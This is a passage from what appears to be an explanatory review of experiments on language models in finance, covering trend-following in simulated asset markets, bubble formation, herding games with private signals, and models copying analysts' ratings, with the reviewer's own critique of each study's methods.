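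Six questions tested preferences. In one, a person receives $1,000 and chooses between a sure gain of $500 and a 50% chance of gaining $1,000. In a second scenario, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are the same in both scenarios, but most people take the sure gain in the first and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed this pattern all 100 times, while Llama 3 70B never did.

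The other ten questions tested beliefs, such as estimates of probability. Bini and colleagues counted an answer as rational if it followed standard economic theory, and as human-like if it matched the usual human mistake. The table shows how the share of each kind of answer changed, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: human-like |
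|---|---|---|---|---|
| From older to newer models | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
| From smaller to larger models | −33 | +22 (not significant) | +24 | −16 |

Four of the belief questions come closest to testing extrapolation, because they check whether a model concludes too much from a small sample or ignores how common something is to begin with. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all four correctly every time. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B each never answered one of the four correctly, but were right at least 88% of the time on the other three.

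Another question tested the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of one outcome makes the opposite outcome more likely. Of the 16 questions, it comes closest to testing for an unfounded contrarian view, and all four large models answered it correctly every time. The contrarian lead is therefore unlikely to come from a belief that runs must end. This inference is tentative because these models are older than those in the argument test and may have learned the answer to this famous question in training.

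If a buy or sell call counts as a preference and a return forecast as a belief, the results from Bini and colleagues would suggest that newer models make more human-like calls and more accurate forecasts, but not that their calls become contrarian. Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't fit the pattern for beliefs, since it was the newest model in the market test and extrapolated the most.

### One experiment to separate the explanations

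A single experiment could test all five explanations by running the same models under every combination of the conditions. The design below is a proposal, not a published study.

Researchers would start with 100 return histories from after the models' training cutoffs and add a mirror image of each one, in which a 4% gain becomes a 4% loss. Each history would appear in 24 versions:

- as a table of returns, or as a momentum argument and a contrarian argument based on those returns
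- with a real company name, or with no name
- with a horizon of one week, a horizon of twelve months, or no stated horizon
- with a request for a percentage forecast, or for a buy or sell call

This makes 4,800 prompts per model, slightly more than the 4,270 decisions per model in the ordinary balanced test. Several people or models should write the arguments, and their order should alternate.

One score can cover both kinds of answer:

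trend score = share of positive answers after a rise − share of positive answers after a fall

A call counts as positive if it is "buy", and a forecast counts as positive if it is above the model's own median. Counting every forecast above zero as positive would hide extrapolation in a model like GPT-4o, which almost never predicts a loss. A positive trend score indicates momentum-following, and a negative one a contrarian lean. Qwen3-235B scored −0.68 in the argument test.

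| If this difference matters most | Expected trend scores |
|---|---|
| Arguments or numbers | Negative with arguments and positive with numbers, for both calls and forecasts |
| Named or unnamed companies | Negative with real names and positive without them, whatever the form of the evidence |
| Horizon | Negative at one week and positive at twelve months; negative with no horizon if models assume a short one |
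| Call or forecast | Negative for calls and positive for forecasts, even with identical evidence |
| Model | Each model keeps the same sign in all versions, but the sign differs between models |

The effect of one difference may also depend on another. For example, arguments might make a model contrarian only when it has to choose between buying and selling, so the trend score would be negative for calls based on arguments and positive everywhere else. Comparing calls with forecasts using only tables of returns would then wrongly suggest that the type of answer doesn't matter.

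## Do models chase trends when they trade in simulated markets?

Models often chase trends in simulated markets, but the effect on prices varies widely. In one 2026 experiment, model traders responded to a price rise by forecasting further rises, even though their instructions stated what the share was worth. The price then climbed far above that value with some models but barely moved with others. In a second 2026 experiment, several models produced larger bubbles (prices far above what an asset is worth) than people had in the same market, while three others kept the price at or very near the correct level.

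### Why a known value makes a cleaner test

Someone who buys a real share after its price has risen may be chasing the trend, or may have read good news about the company. Laboratory markets have no such news. If the asset's average payment never changes, traders learn nothing new about what it is worth from a price rise.

The two main experiments both use an asset whose value stays constant:

fundamental value = average payment per round / interest rate

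Suppose a share pays 0.7 units of cash per round on average, and cash earns 5% interest per round. The share is worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14, because at that price its payments also return 5%. At a price of 20 they return only 3.5%, so a buyer would do worse than with cash unless the price rose by at least 0.3 per round. Paying 20 therefore makes sense only as a bet on a further rise.

A price above the fundamental value is too high, but a forecast above it may still be accurate. If other traders have just pushed the price of a share worth 14 from 18 to 20, someone who predicts 22 for the next round may well be right.

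### Trading a share worth 14

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) tested 14 models in a simulated market. Each trader was an agent, a copy of a model that kept its own notes and made its own decisions. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and 4 shares. A share paid either 0.4 or 1.0 per round with equal probability. After three practice rounds and 20 real ones, the experimenters bought back every share for 14. In the prompt, they told agents to maximise their final wealth and stated that a share's fundamental value was exactly 14 at all times.

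Single-model markets had 20 agents, and mixed markets had 24, split equally between two models. Each round, an agent received recent prices and its own notes from the round before. It then forecast the price for the current round and for two, five and ten rounds later, and placed its orders. Each forecast within 2.5 units of the actual price earned a bonus of 5 units of cash. Agents could not borrow or sell short.

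An auction used the orders to set a single price, the one at which the most shares could change hands. Suppose buyers want 3 shares at up to 16, 2 more at up to 15, and 4 more at up to 14. Sellers offer 2 shares at 14 or above, 2 more at 15 or above, and 5 more at 17 or above. At 14, buyers want 9 shares but sellers offer only 2. At 16, sellers offer 4 but buyers want only 3. At 15, buyers want 5 and sellers offer 4, so 4 shares change hands, all at 15.

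### Forecasts followed the trend

When the price had risen by 10% in the latest round, agents' forecasts of the return in the current round were 1.2 percentage points higher (a weight of 0.121 on the latest return). Their forecasts of the total return up to ten rounds later were 6.1 points higher (a weight of 0.608).

The longer forecast adds up the returns of ten rounds, so 6.1 points is only about 0.6 points per round. The agents expected the trend to continue but weaken, whereas Ouyang and Sui conclude that agents turn short trends into long ones. When the researchers also controlled for the round and the particular simulation, the ten-round weight fell to 0.438, slightly below the five-round weight of 0.468.

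The agents also relied on older returns than GPT-4o did when Chen and colleagues asked it to rank stocks. For the current round, the return from the round before the latest one had a weight of 0.219, which was larger than the weight on the latest return.

Some of this trend-following may have been accurate, because prices in these markets adjusted gradually. When agents wanted to buy more than others offered, the price tended to rise in the next round, as the economist Vernon Smith and colleagues had found with human traders in 1988. Forecasts of continued growth over ten rounds are harder to defend, because the average price across all the markets rose above 14 in the early rounds and then fell back.

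Several models kept the price almost exactly at 14, so they had almost no trend to follow. The estimated weights must therefore come mainly from the models whose prices moved, and they don't show that every model would extrapolate equally from the same price rise.

### Expecting a rise and selling anyway

Although agents predicted that recent price rises would continue, they were 5 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when the latest price was above the average price they had paid. The difference fell to 3.3 points when Ouyang and Sui controlled for the agents' forecasts, the round and the simulation. They interpret this tendency to sell after a gain as the disposition effect.

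The measure of gains leaves another explanation open. It treats the four shares that each agent received at the start as bought at 14, the fundamental value. An agent that bought no more shares therefore had a "gain" whenever the share was overpriced, and selling an overpriced share is sensible. Controlling for forecasts doesn't fully solve this, because an agent that expects the price to stay at 20 should still sell and earn interest. A better test would compare agents in the same round of the same market, who face the same current price but bought their shares at different prices.

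Agents acted on their forecasts. With the same controls for round and simulation, an agent that forecast a return 10 percentage points higher for the current round was about 5 percentage points more likely to be a net buyer. Ouyang and Sui contrast this with research on real investors, who change their portfolios surprisingly little when their expectations change. The comparison is loose because no people traded in this market. Ouyang and Sui suggest that the link is close partly because the agents wrote their forecasts just before their orders, in the same answer, so each forecast was part of the text the model was continuing.

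Their estimates come from separate equations, so they allow only a rough comparison of the two effects. After a single 10% rise, an agent's higher forecast for the current round makes it about 0.6 points more likely to buy, while going from a loss to a gain makes it 3 to 4 points more likely to sell. After four 10% rises in a row, the effect of the forecasts grows to about 3 points and nearly offsets the greater tendency to sell. The estimates show how an agent can expect a trend to continue and still trade against it.

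### Some models priced the share almost perfectly

Ouyang and Sui measured mispricing as the squared difference between the price and 14, averaged across rounds. The square root of that average gives a typical gap in units of cash.

| Model (single-model markets) | Mean squared error | Typical gap from 14 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Cogito v2 671B | 0.25 | 0.5 |
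| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.26 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| Grok 3 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.6 | 2.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.3 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.7 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 106.0 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 113.8 | 10.7 |

The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models are at opposite ends of the table, so size can't explain the difference between them. Ouyang and Sui suggest that changes in architecture or training can transform how a model behaves in a market.

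Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 both kept the price close to 14, and both had sided with contrarian arguments in the test by Lee and colleagues. A trader who bets against price rises would help prevent a bubble. But these models could also have kept the price near 14 by using the value stated in the prompt, so their agreement with the earlier test is weak evidence of a general contrarian view.

Pairing a bubble-prone model with a steadier one often reduced the mispricing. For example, the price stayed much closer to 14 in a market of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini agents than in one with GPT-4o mini alone. In other pairs, the price strayed about as far as it did with the more bubble-prone model alone.

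### Prompts that enlarge or shrink a bubble

To see how agents reasoned during bubbles, Ouyang and Sui had a DeepSeek model score the agents' notes from 0 to 1 for each of 20 kinds of reasoning. When the price was above 14, the notes scored 0.18 higher for following price trends and 0.21 higher for planning to resell at a higher price. The second result suggests that some agents identified the share as overpriced and bought it anyway. However, the scoring prompt included the price, the fundamental value and recent returns. These figures can indicate a bubble, so they may have influenced the scores independently of the notes.

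The researchers got stronger evidence by changing the agents' instructions. For each kind of reasoning, they wrote one prompt encouraging it and one discouraging it, and gave the same prompt to every agent in a market. The published results have no unit, but they look like average market prices, since reasoning scores can't exceed 1. Without an added prompt, the average was 17.0.

| Reasoning that the prompt targeted | Result when encouraged | Result when discouraged |
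|---|---|---|
| Believing that "this time is different" | 22.5 | 14.9 |
| Following price trends | 22.3 | 15.4 |
| Buying in order to resell at a higher price | 22.0 | 15.4 |
| Extrapolating past prices | 20.2 | 14.7 |
| Selling winners and keeping losers | 15.2 | 16.5 |
| Fearing losses | 14.1 | 16.8 |

Encouraging trend-following raised the average by 5.3 units, and discouraging it lowered the average by 1.5. Encouraging agents to sell winners seems to have reduced the bubble, as one would expect if such sales hold back a rising price, but both this reduction and the increase from encouraging extrapolation could be due to chance. Many of the other prompts made little difference. For instance, encouraging agents to follow the crowd left the average at 17.1.

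The prompt that discouraged trend-following also told agents to prioritize the constant fundamental value, so part of its effect may have come from repeating the right answer. Ouyang and Sui propose that regulators could require such instructions in trading systems. That would be harder with real shares, because nobody could write the correct value into the prompt.

### When forecasts set the price

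In the second experiment, reported in *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026), six agents advised imaginary pension funds by forecasting a share price over 50 periods, but didn't trade themselves. Higher forecasts made the funds buy more, which raised the price. The researchers copied this market from Hommes and colleagues' 2008 experiment with people so they could compare the results directly.

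The share paid 3 guilders per period on average and cash earned 5%, so the fundamental value was 3 / 0.05 = 60. The price in each period came from this equation:

price = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05

If all six agents forecast 60, the price is 63 / 1.05 = 60. If they all forecast 100, it is 103 / 1.05, or about 98, so high forecasts are nearly self-fulfilling. Agents earned 1,300 points for a perfect forecast and nothing if they missed by 7 or more. If all six kept forecasting 100, each would miss by 1.9 and still earn about 1,204 points per period, although the share would be overpriced by more than 60%.

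The equation pulls the price back towards 60, but only weakly. If everyone forecasts the last price, the gap to 60 shrinks by about 5% per period. A bubble grows only if agents forecast prices far enough above the last one to overcome that pull.

The prompt didn't state the value of 60, but the agents could have calculated it from the average payment and the interest rate, which they knew. They didn't know the price equation or how many others were forecasting. An agent learned that forecasts were capped at 1,000 only if it tried to submit a higher one.

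Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the asset's fundamental value, for at least three periods in a row. The table shows the results for people and for 10 of the 15 models, with six copies of the same model in each market.

| Forecasters | Markets with a bubble | Average price relative to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 6 of 6 | 617% above |
| OLMO3-7B-Think | 17 of 17 | 608% above |
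| Qwen3-14B | 20 of 20 | 325% above |
| People (2008) | 5 of 6 | 240% above |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 of 15 | 212% above |
| o3 | 6 of 6 | 142% above |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 of 6 | 26% above |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 of 6 | 1% above |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 of 6 | Equal on average |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 6 | Equal |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 of 6 | Equal |

The other five models produced no bubbles, and their average prices ranged from 4% below to 14% above the fundamental value. Gemini 3 Flash forecast exactly 60 every time. GPT-4.1's prices fluctuated around 60, and most of its agents made systematic forecasting errors.

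A price above 60 doesn't prove that agents were chasing a trend. If the gap to 60 grows by exactly 5% per period, the rising price makes up for the low payments, and the share is as good an investment as cash. Saxena and colleagues therefore tested whether the gap grew faster than 5%. It clearly did in all six of o3-mini's bubbles and in 19 of Qwen3-14B's 20, but in only one of o3's six.

### More reasoning produced more bubbles in one model

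Qwen3-14B produced a bubble in all 20 markets with its step-by-step reasoning turned on, and in none of 40 with it turned off. Saxena and colleagues then left reasoning off but encouraged the model to look for accelerating trends, for example by fitting a curve to past prices. Bubbles appeared in 52% of another 40 markets.

Fitting a curve takes more skill than repeating the last price, and it can produce much higher forecasts. If a price has risen by 2, then 3, then 4, a forecaster who extends the pattern predicts a rise of 5. Saxena and colleagues argue that bubbles come from models that can extend a trend this way but don't base their forecasts on the fundamental value. In their data, the weakest models rarely produced bubbles and the strongest mostly forecast 60. This pattern is plausible but not well tested, since the data cover only 15 models.

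The models may also have done well because they recognized the experiment. When the researchers showed models the instructions and asked which experiment they came from, o3, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 all identified the 2008 study. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes mentioned the price equation, which was not in its prompt. This is similar to look-ahead bias, because a model's training text may contain the theory behind the test.

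o3 recognized the experiment but still produced a bubble in each of its six markets. Qwen3-14B showed no sign of knowing the experiment, so its resemblance to people is unlikely to come from memory. It is unclear whether Gemini 3 Flash calculated the value of 60 or recalled it. Changing the payment and the interest rate would rule out simple recall of the number, although a model could still remember the method.

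### Models that learned to follow the trend

Models that forecast the correct value on their own abandoned it when others chased the trend. Saxena and colleagues put either one Gemini 3 Flash agent or one GPT-5 Mini agent in a market with five Qwen3-14B agents. Each began by forecasting the correct value, 60, but earned little as the price moved away from it and switched to following the trend.

This was a sensible response to the rules, which rewarded accurate forecasts of the price, not of the fundamental value. An agent that kept forecasting 60 while the price was 500 would earn nothing. The same model, with the same goal, can therefore appear to ignore trends in one market and follow them in another.

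The two models adapted differently. GPT-5 Mini first based its forecasts on the fundamental value, then gradually shifted to a mixture of value and trend, and finally to the trend alone. Gemini 3 Flash tried to work out how the other agents were forecasting, predicted their next forecasts and based its own on those predictions. It averaged 536 points per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents in its markets. GPT-5 Mini averaged 320, compared with 406 for the Qwen agents in its markets.

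Gemini's success made the market less stable. After a bubble peaked, the price took an average of 5.9 periods to fall by half when Gemini was present, compared with 8.6 in markets with only Qwen agents. GPT-5 Mini calmed the market, and bubbles took 9.2 periods to peak when it was present, compared with 6.6 in all-Qwen markets and 6.1 with Gemini.

Saxena and colleagues also ran a market with six different models 50 times. Only two of the six, Qwen3-14B and OLMO3-7B-Think, produced bubbles on their own, yet bubbles formed in 52% of the runs. In 12% of all runs, the price was fairly stable for the first 25 periods and became highly unstable only in the second half. The steadier models must have contributed to the bubbles. If Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini had always forecast 60, the price could not have exceeded about 657 even if the other four had forecast the maximum of 1,000, but actual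 prices went well above that.

### Markets where models stayed closer to the value

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment, found much smaller bubbles among models than among people. It used the auction market with a share worth 14, but ran it for 30 rounds, and compared six models with 19 markets of human traders. The average price was typically about 21 units away from 14 in the human markets, about 5 units away for GPT-3.5, the least accurate model, and less than 1 unit away for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

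Not all of the errors came from chasing a rising price. Grok-2 and Mistral Large produced a bubble and a crash, and GPT-3.5's price kept climbing without a crash, but Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below 14 before the price recovered. Henning and colleagues also ran three markets with all six models together. Two stayed close to 14, and the third had a clear bubble, though a smaller one than people usually produce.

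In a third type of market, model traders pushed prices towards the fair value. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) showed each agent a slightly inaccurate estimate of this value in every round. The fair value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and dropped to 90 after two-thirds. The other traders bought and sold at random. As Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite agents replaced these random traders, the average pricing error fell steadily, reaching between 1.3 and 2.1 when only model traders were left.

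The benefit depended on whether the agents trusted the estimate. When Ross and colleagues gave every agent eight comments saying the estimate was 25 to 30% too high, adding more model traders made prices less accurate. With only model traders, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. The comments also told agents to trade on a lower value, so the experiment partly tested whether they followed misleading instructions. It doesn't show that they would invent a false trend themselves.

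*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that model traders were worse than human traders at settling on the equilibrium price in double auctions, where both buyers and sellers make offers. Models can fail in this way without chasing a trend.

### Why the results differ

The rules of the market explain part of the disagreement. In the forecasting market, agents spend no money, so only the hidden cap of 1,000 limits their forecasts. Auction traders can spend only the cash they have, and they know that the experimenters will pay 14 for each share at the end, so the last buyers in a bubble lose money. This helps explain why some models outdid people in the forecasting market, while even the worst models in the auctions stayed closer to the fundamental value than the people Henning and colleagues tested.

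What agents are told about an asset's value also affects how they trade, but stating the value isn't enough to prevent a bubble. Ross and colleagues gave their agents an estimate of the value every round, and the agents mostly traded towards it. Ouyang and Sui stated the exact value, and several of their models still produced large bubbles.

The choice of model also can't fully explain the results, because the same models behaved differently in very similar auctions. GPT-4o's typical gap from 14 was 0.9 units for Henning and colleagues and 5.3 for Ouyang and Sui. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gaps were 0.7 and 4.3, respectively. Henning and colleagues gave agents less direct information about the value, but warned them more than once that shares bought for more than 14 might end up worth only 14. They also limited order prices to within 20% of the last market price. The limit alone can't explain the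 small bubbles, since people faced it too and produced large ones. The warning is a more promising explanation, which testers could check by adding it to Ouyang and Sui's prompt.

GPT-4o mini, another example, had the second-largest mispricing in the auctions that Ouyang and Sui ran but produced no bubbles in the forecasting market. A model's tendency to create bubbles therefore depends on the market, so testing a model in one market is not enough to measure this tendency.

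An assigned role can also override whatever leaning a model has. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) assigned agents roles such as value investor, momentum trader or contrarian, sometimes with a single sentence of instruction. The agents kept to their roles even when this lost them money, and whether bubbles formed depended on the mix of roles. When an agent told to follow momentum does so, this shows that the model can follow instructions, but not that it prefers momentum.

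A few runs can give a misleading picture of a market that mixes different models. If bubbles form in half of all runs, as they did when Saxena and colleagues combined six models, there is a one-in-eight chance that three runs will show no bubble. None of these experiments put people and models in the same market, so they can't show whether human traders would draw the steadier models into a bubble or the models would calm the people.

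## Do models follow other people or their own information?

In a trading game, four models almost never followed other traders, even when doing so would have earned them more. But when models read analysts' reports on companies, they often copied the analyst's rating, even if the experimenters had made it up.

Both experiments test herding, which means following other people against one's own information. Herding differs from following momentum, which requires only past prices, and from simple agreement, since models can give the same advice without seeing each other's answers.

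### A trading game with private signals

The game comes from *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Cipriani and Guarino, 2008), an experiment with 32 finance professionals in London. Hansen and Lee, at the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), repeated it with language models in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). They updated the work in Hansen and Lee (2026).

Eight traders deal in a share that is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. In each of eight rounds, a computer picks one trader, who can buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. That trader receives a private signal, good or bad, which is right 70% of the time. Everyone sees the price and the earlier trades, but not the other traders' signals. At the end, a buyer earns the share's value minus the price paid, and a seller earns the price minus the value.

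Before each pick, all eight traders state what they would do with a good signal and with a bad one. A trader who would buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one is following the signal, while one who would make the same trade either way is ignoring it. Ignoring the signal counts as herding if the trade matches the majority of earlier trades, and as contrarian if it goes against the majority.

Here, a "contrarian" trades against the crowd regardless of the private signal. It need not expect prices to reverse, unlike a contrarian in the tests with written arguments.

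### When is it best to follow the crowd?

The answer depends on how fast the price reacts to trades. In one game, called the certain-news game here, every trader has a signal, and the computer takes this into account when it sets the price. A first trader who buys reveals a good signal, so the price rises from 50 to 70. The share is then worth 84 on average if the second trader also has a good signal, and 50 if the second signal is bad, because the two signals cancel out. The second trader should therefore buy at 70 with a good signal and sell with a bad one. Traders in every later round should also follow their own signals, because the price already reflects everything that earlier trades revealed.

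In the uncertain-news game, there is a 15% chance that anyone has received news about the share. If there is news, each trader has a 95% chance of getting a signal. The computer therefore calculates that a trade has only a 14% chance of coming from an informed trader (0.15 × 0.95), and it moves the price slowly. But a trader who receives a signal knows there is news, and can learn more from earlier trades than the price reflects.

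The table applies Hansen and Lee's equations to the first few trades, assuming that earlier traders followed their own signals.

| Earlier trades | Price | Average value after a good signal | Average value after a bad signal | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 70 | 30 | Follow the signal |
| One buy | 54 | 84 | 49 | Follow the signal |
| Two buys | 58 | 92 | 69 | Buy either way |

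After two buys, herding is the most profitable choice, so a trader with a bad signal should still buy. The two earlier traders probably had good signals, which together outweigh one bad signal, and the share costs only 58 but is worth 69 on average. Contrarian trading is never the best choice in either game.

### The models followed their own signals

Hansen and Lee tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. The table compares the four models' average results with those of the finance professionals, as percentages of all decisions.

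| Decision | People, certain news | Models, certain news | People, uncertain news | Models, uncertain news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 45.7 | 61.0 | 50.9 | 97.4 |
| Follow one signal, do nothing on the other | 19.6 | 29.5 | 20.1 | 2.6 |
| Herd | 4.9 | 0 | 6.2 | 0 |
| Trade as a contrarian | 8.9 | 9.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Same trade on both signals, no majority to follow | 5.2 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |
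| Do nothing on either signal | 12.3 | 0.1 | 16.5 | 0 |
| Trade against both signals | 3.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The models herded less than people, though people rarely herded either. A larger difference is that people often did nothing regardless of their signal, which the models almost never did.

The human figures for herding and contrarian trading are estimates, because Hansen and Lee had to simulate part of the breakdown. They estimate that 2.4% of people's decisions in the uncertain-news game were contrarian, whereas Cipriani and Guarino reported that contrarian trading disappeared in that game.

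In the uncertain-news game, following the signal was often the less profitable choice, although Hansen and Lee call it "rational". Herding would have been best in 37% of the models' decisions, but they never herded. For people, it would have been best in about 40% of decisions, and they herded in roughly a tenth of those.

The models differed more in the certain-news game. Llama 3 followed its signal in 98% of decisions and Claude 3.7 in 71%, compared with 38% for Nova Pro and 37% for Claude 3.5. Nova Pro and Claude 3.5 often traded on one signal and did not trade on the other. Each Claude model made contrarian choices about 18% of the time.

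Each model played only four sessions of each game, and the eight traders in a session were copies of the same model with nearly the same information. The hundreds of decisions behind each percentage are therefore far from independent. But when Hansen and Lee ran ten sessions of the uncertain-news game, the models still herded in only 0.3% of decisions, although herding was the best choice in 66% of them.

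### Why the models missed the chance to herd

The models' explanations suggest that they often left the earlier trades out of their calculations. In one round of the uncertain-news game, there had been four buys and one sell, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 reasoned that the share was worth 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, so it would buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one. Those values are correct only for a trader who has seen no trades. Given the earlier trades, the share was worth 96 with a good signal and 83 with a bad one. By Claude 3.7's values, selling on a bad signal would gain about 32, but it would actually lose about 21 on average.

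The same mistake explains the contrarian trades. In a certain-news session, the price had fallen to 15.52 after several sales. One agent with a bad signal still chose to buy because it valued the share at 30. The price already reflected the bad news behind the earlier sales, so the share was worth about 7. The agent treated the low price as a bargain because it had ignored the reason for the fall, not because it predicted a rebound.

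This also explains why the models scored 97% for following their signals in the uncertain-news game. A trader who ignores all earlier trades always values the share at 70 or 30. The price can't rise above 70 until there have been at least six more buys than sells, so such a trader would almost always follow the signal.

Llama 3 is an exception. Hansen and Lee had Claude 3.7 classify the models' explanations from the uncertain-news game. The two Claude models valued the share from the signal alone in 99% of their explanations, but Llama 3 did so in only 4%. Llama 3 mentioned the trend or the earlier trades in about 31% of its explanations, yet it followed its signal every time. Written explanations may not show how a model reached its decision, so this evidence is only suggestive.

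The instructions may have made herding harder to spot. Hansen and Lee told the models that the price would adjust as if most trades came from uninformed traders, but didn't give them the 15% and 95% figures. A model could still have worked out that two buys probably meant two good signals.

*Steering the Herd* (2025) found that model agents also resisted following the crowd. They reacted too strongly to private signals that contradicted their beliefs and too weakly to those that agreed with them, so they needed a stronger public consensus than a perfect reasoner would before they ignored their own signals.

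### Telling the models to herd

Hansen and Lee also told the models when to herd, by adding a note to the prompt that it was "optimal to follow the herd" and buy, or sell, regardless of the signal. In the uncertain-news game, herding rose from zero to 75% of decisions for Claude 3.5 and Llama 3, and to 40% for Claude 3.7. Nova Pro still never herded. It usually traded on one signal and did nothing on the other.

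Some of these notes were probably wrong. Under the published equations, herding is never best before the third of the eight rounds, so it can be best in at most 75% of them. Yet Hansen and Lee report that it was best in 87.5% of rounds for Claude 3.5, Llama 3 and Nova Pro, which is every round except the first. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 also made the same trade on both signals in exactly 87.5% of decisions. They seem to have obeyed every note, even when the crowd they were instructed to follow didn't exist or had traded the other way.

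The average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units of the game's currency. This probably overstates the benefit, because the equations treat each earlier trade as evidence of the trader's private signal, even when the trader was told to ignore that signal.

Reversing the usual meanings of red and green also had a large effect on some models. In the original game, a white signal was good and a blue one was bad. Using green for good and red for bad made little difference. When Hansen and Lee made red good and green bad, Claude 3.5 bought on every bad signal and sold on every good one. In the uncertain-news game with the same reversed colours, Llama 3 herded in 36% of decisions, while Claude 3.7 and Nova Pro followed their signals every time. So some models herded or made errors because of what the colours usually mean, even though the instructions defined them clearly.

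Herding stayed below 1% of decisions under several other changes. Hansen and Lee described the agents as professional traders, automated advisers, or ordinary people driven partly by greed and fear. In other versions, they made the game's currency worthless or worth a million pounds per unit.

### What the game can say about real markets

A trader who ignores the crowd can lose money and still help the market, because each trade then reveals a new signal. Hansen and Lee simulated 100 trades in the uncertain-news game, using the behaviour they had measured. In three-quarters of the runs, the final price was within 0.51 of the true value with ordinary model traders and within 0.13 with traders told when to herd. In the worst run with traders told when to herd, however, the gap was almost 100. If the first few signals are wrong, traders can herd around the wrong value and keep later signals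 from correcting the price.

These results are hard to apply mainly because real traders don't receive labelled private signals. In a discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* at a November 2025 workshop, Liu pointed out that almost all the information available to an AI model is public. This makes it unclear what would count as the model's own information, and therefore as not herding. Liu also noted that the human results date from before 2009, and asked how people and AI would trade together. Another suggestion was that finance experts who help to train models may have taught them not to herd.

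Hansen and Lee, who thank Liu for feedback, address some of these points in their 2026 draft. They simulate markets in which half the traders behave like people and half like models, and find that prices still approach the true value. But the simulation keeps each group's behaviour fixed, so it can't show whether people would trade differently once models joined them. Hansen and Lee also acknowledge that investors who use AI to interpret news may get more similar signals, which would make their trades more alike even without herding. They don't test whether training taught the models to avoid herding.

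### Copying an analyst's rating

*Fin-Bias* gave 19 models analyst reports that each open with the analyst's rating, and asked the models to analyse the report logically and give their own rating. The researchers classed the analysts' ratings as bullish, neutral or bearish. The 8,868 reports cover companies in nine sectors and average about 4,000 tokens.

The researchers gave each model three versions of every report: the original, one without the opening sentence, and one with a false rating. For example, they changed "hold" to "sell" in a report on Oracle and left the rest of the text unchanged.

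The table shows how often selected models agreed with the analyst's real rating, and how often they matched the made-up one.

| Model | Agreed with analyst, rating removed | Agreed with analyst, rating shown | Matched made-up rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 94.6% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4 | 89.5% | 95.9% | 48.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.5% | 90.6% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.4% | 98.3% | 36.9% |
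| Mistral-7B | 78.8% | 96.4% | 60.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 87.6% | 97.6% | 11.5% |
| Average of all 19 | 82.9% | 93.8% | 38.2% |

Showing models the analyst's rating raised their agreement with it by an average of 11 percentage points, and this increase is the effect of the rating itself. Agreement was also high without the rating, but that is not evidence of copying. The rest of the report still presents the analyst's case, and 72% of the real ratings were bullish, so a model that always answered "bullish" would agree 72% of the time.

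In one report on Bank of America, the analyst recommended buying. Llama 3 8B rated the shares bullish when the report included this recommendation and neutral when the researchers removed it. The rest of the report, including the analyst's price target of $30, was the same in both versions.

The made-up ratings provide stronger evidence. A model might match a made-up rating because it would have given that rating anyway, but only on reports where it disagrees with the real rating when shown none. GPT-5 disagreed with the real rating on 12.6% of reports but matched the made-up one on 33.5%, so the made-up rating must have changed its answer on at least a fifth of the reports. Gemma-7B matched the made-up rating on 11.5% of reports, below the 12.4% on which it disagreed with the real one, so there is no clear sign that it copied made-up ratings. Larger models were not consistently better at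 resisting them.

The analysts' ratings were poor guides to returns, although giving some weight to a professional's rating can be sensible. The researchers ranked each year's reports by the shares' market-adjusted returns over the next 60 trading days. They labelled the top 30% bullish, the bottom 30% bearish and the rest neutral. The analysts' ratings matched these labels 33% of the time, whereas always answering "neutral" would have matched them 40% of the time.

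### Attempts to reduce the copying

Removing the rating is the simplest remedy, but the rest of the report still contains opinions, so the researchers also deleted every sentence that contained a strongly subjective word from a standard list. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.5%, and GPT-5's from 33.6% to 34.2%.

The researchers then trained three small open-weight models to prefer independent answers over ones that followed the analyst. After training, Qwen3-8B was 38.2% accurate on reports that still contained opinions. The researchers had created the independent answers by showing a model the correct rating and asking it to reason towards that rating. The training may therefore have taught the models which ratings tend to be right as well as how to resist opinions.

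Both methods raised accuracy, but the researchers didn't report how often the trained models copied made-up ratings, which would be the direct test. Even the best accuracy was below the 40% that a model would score by always answering "neutral".

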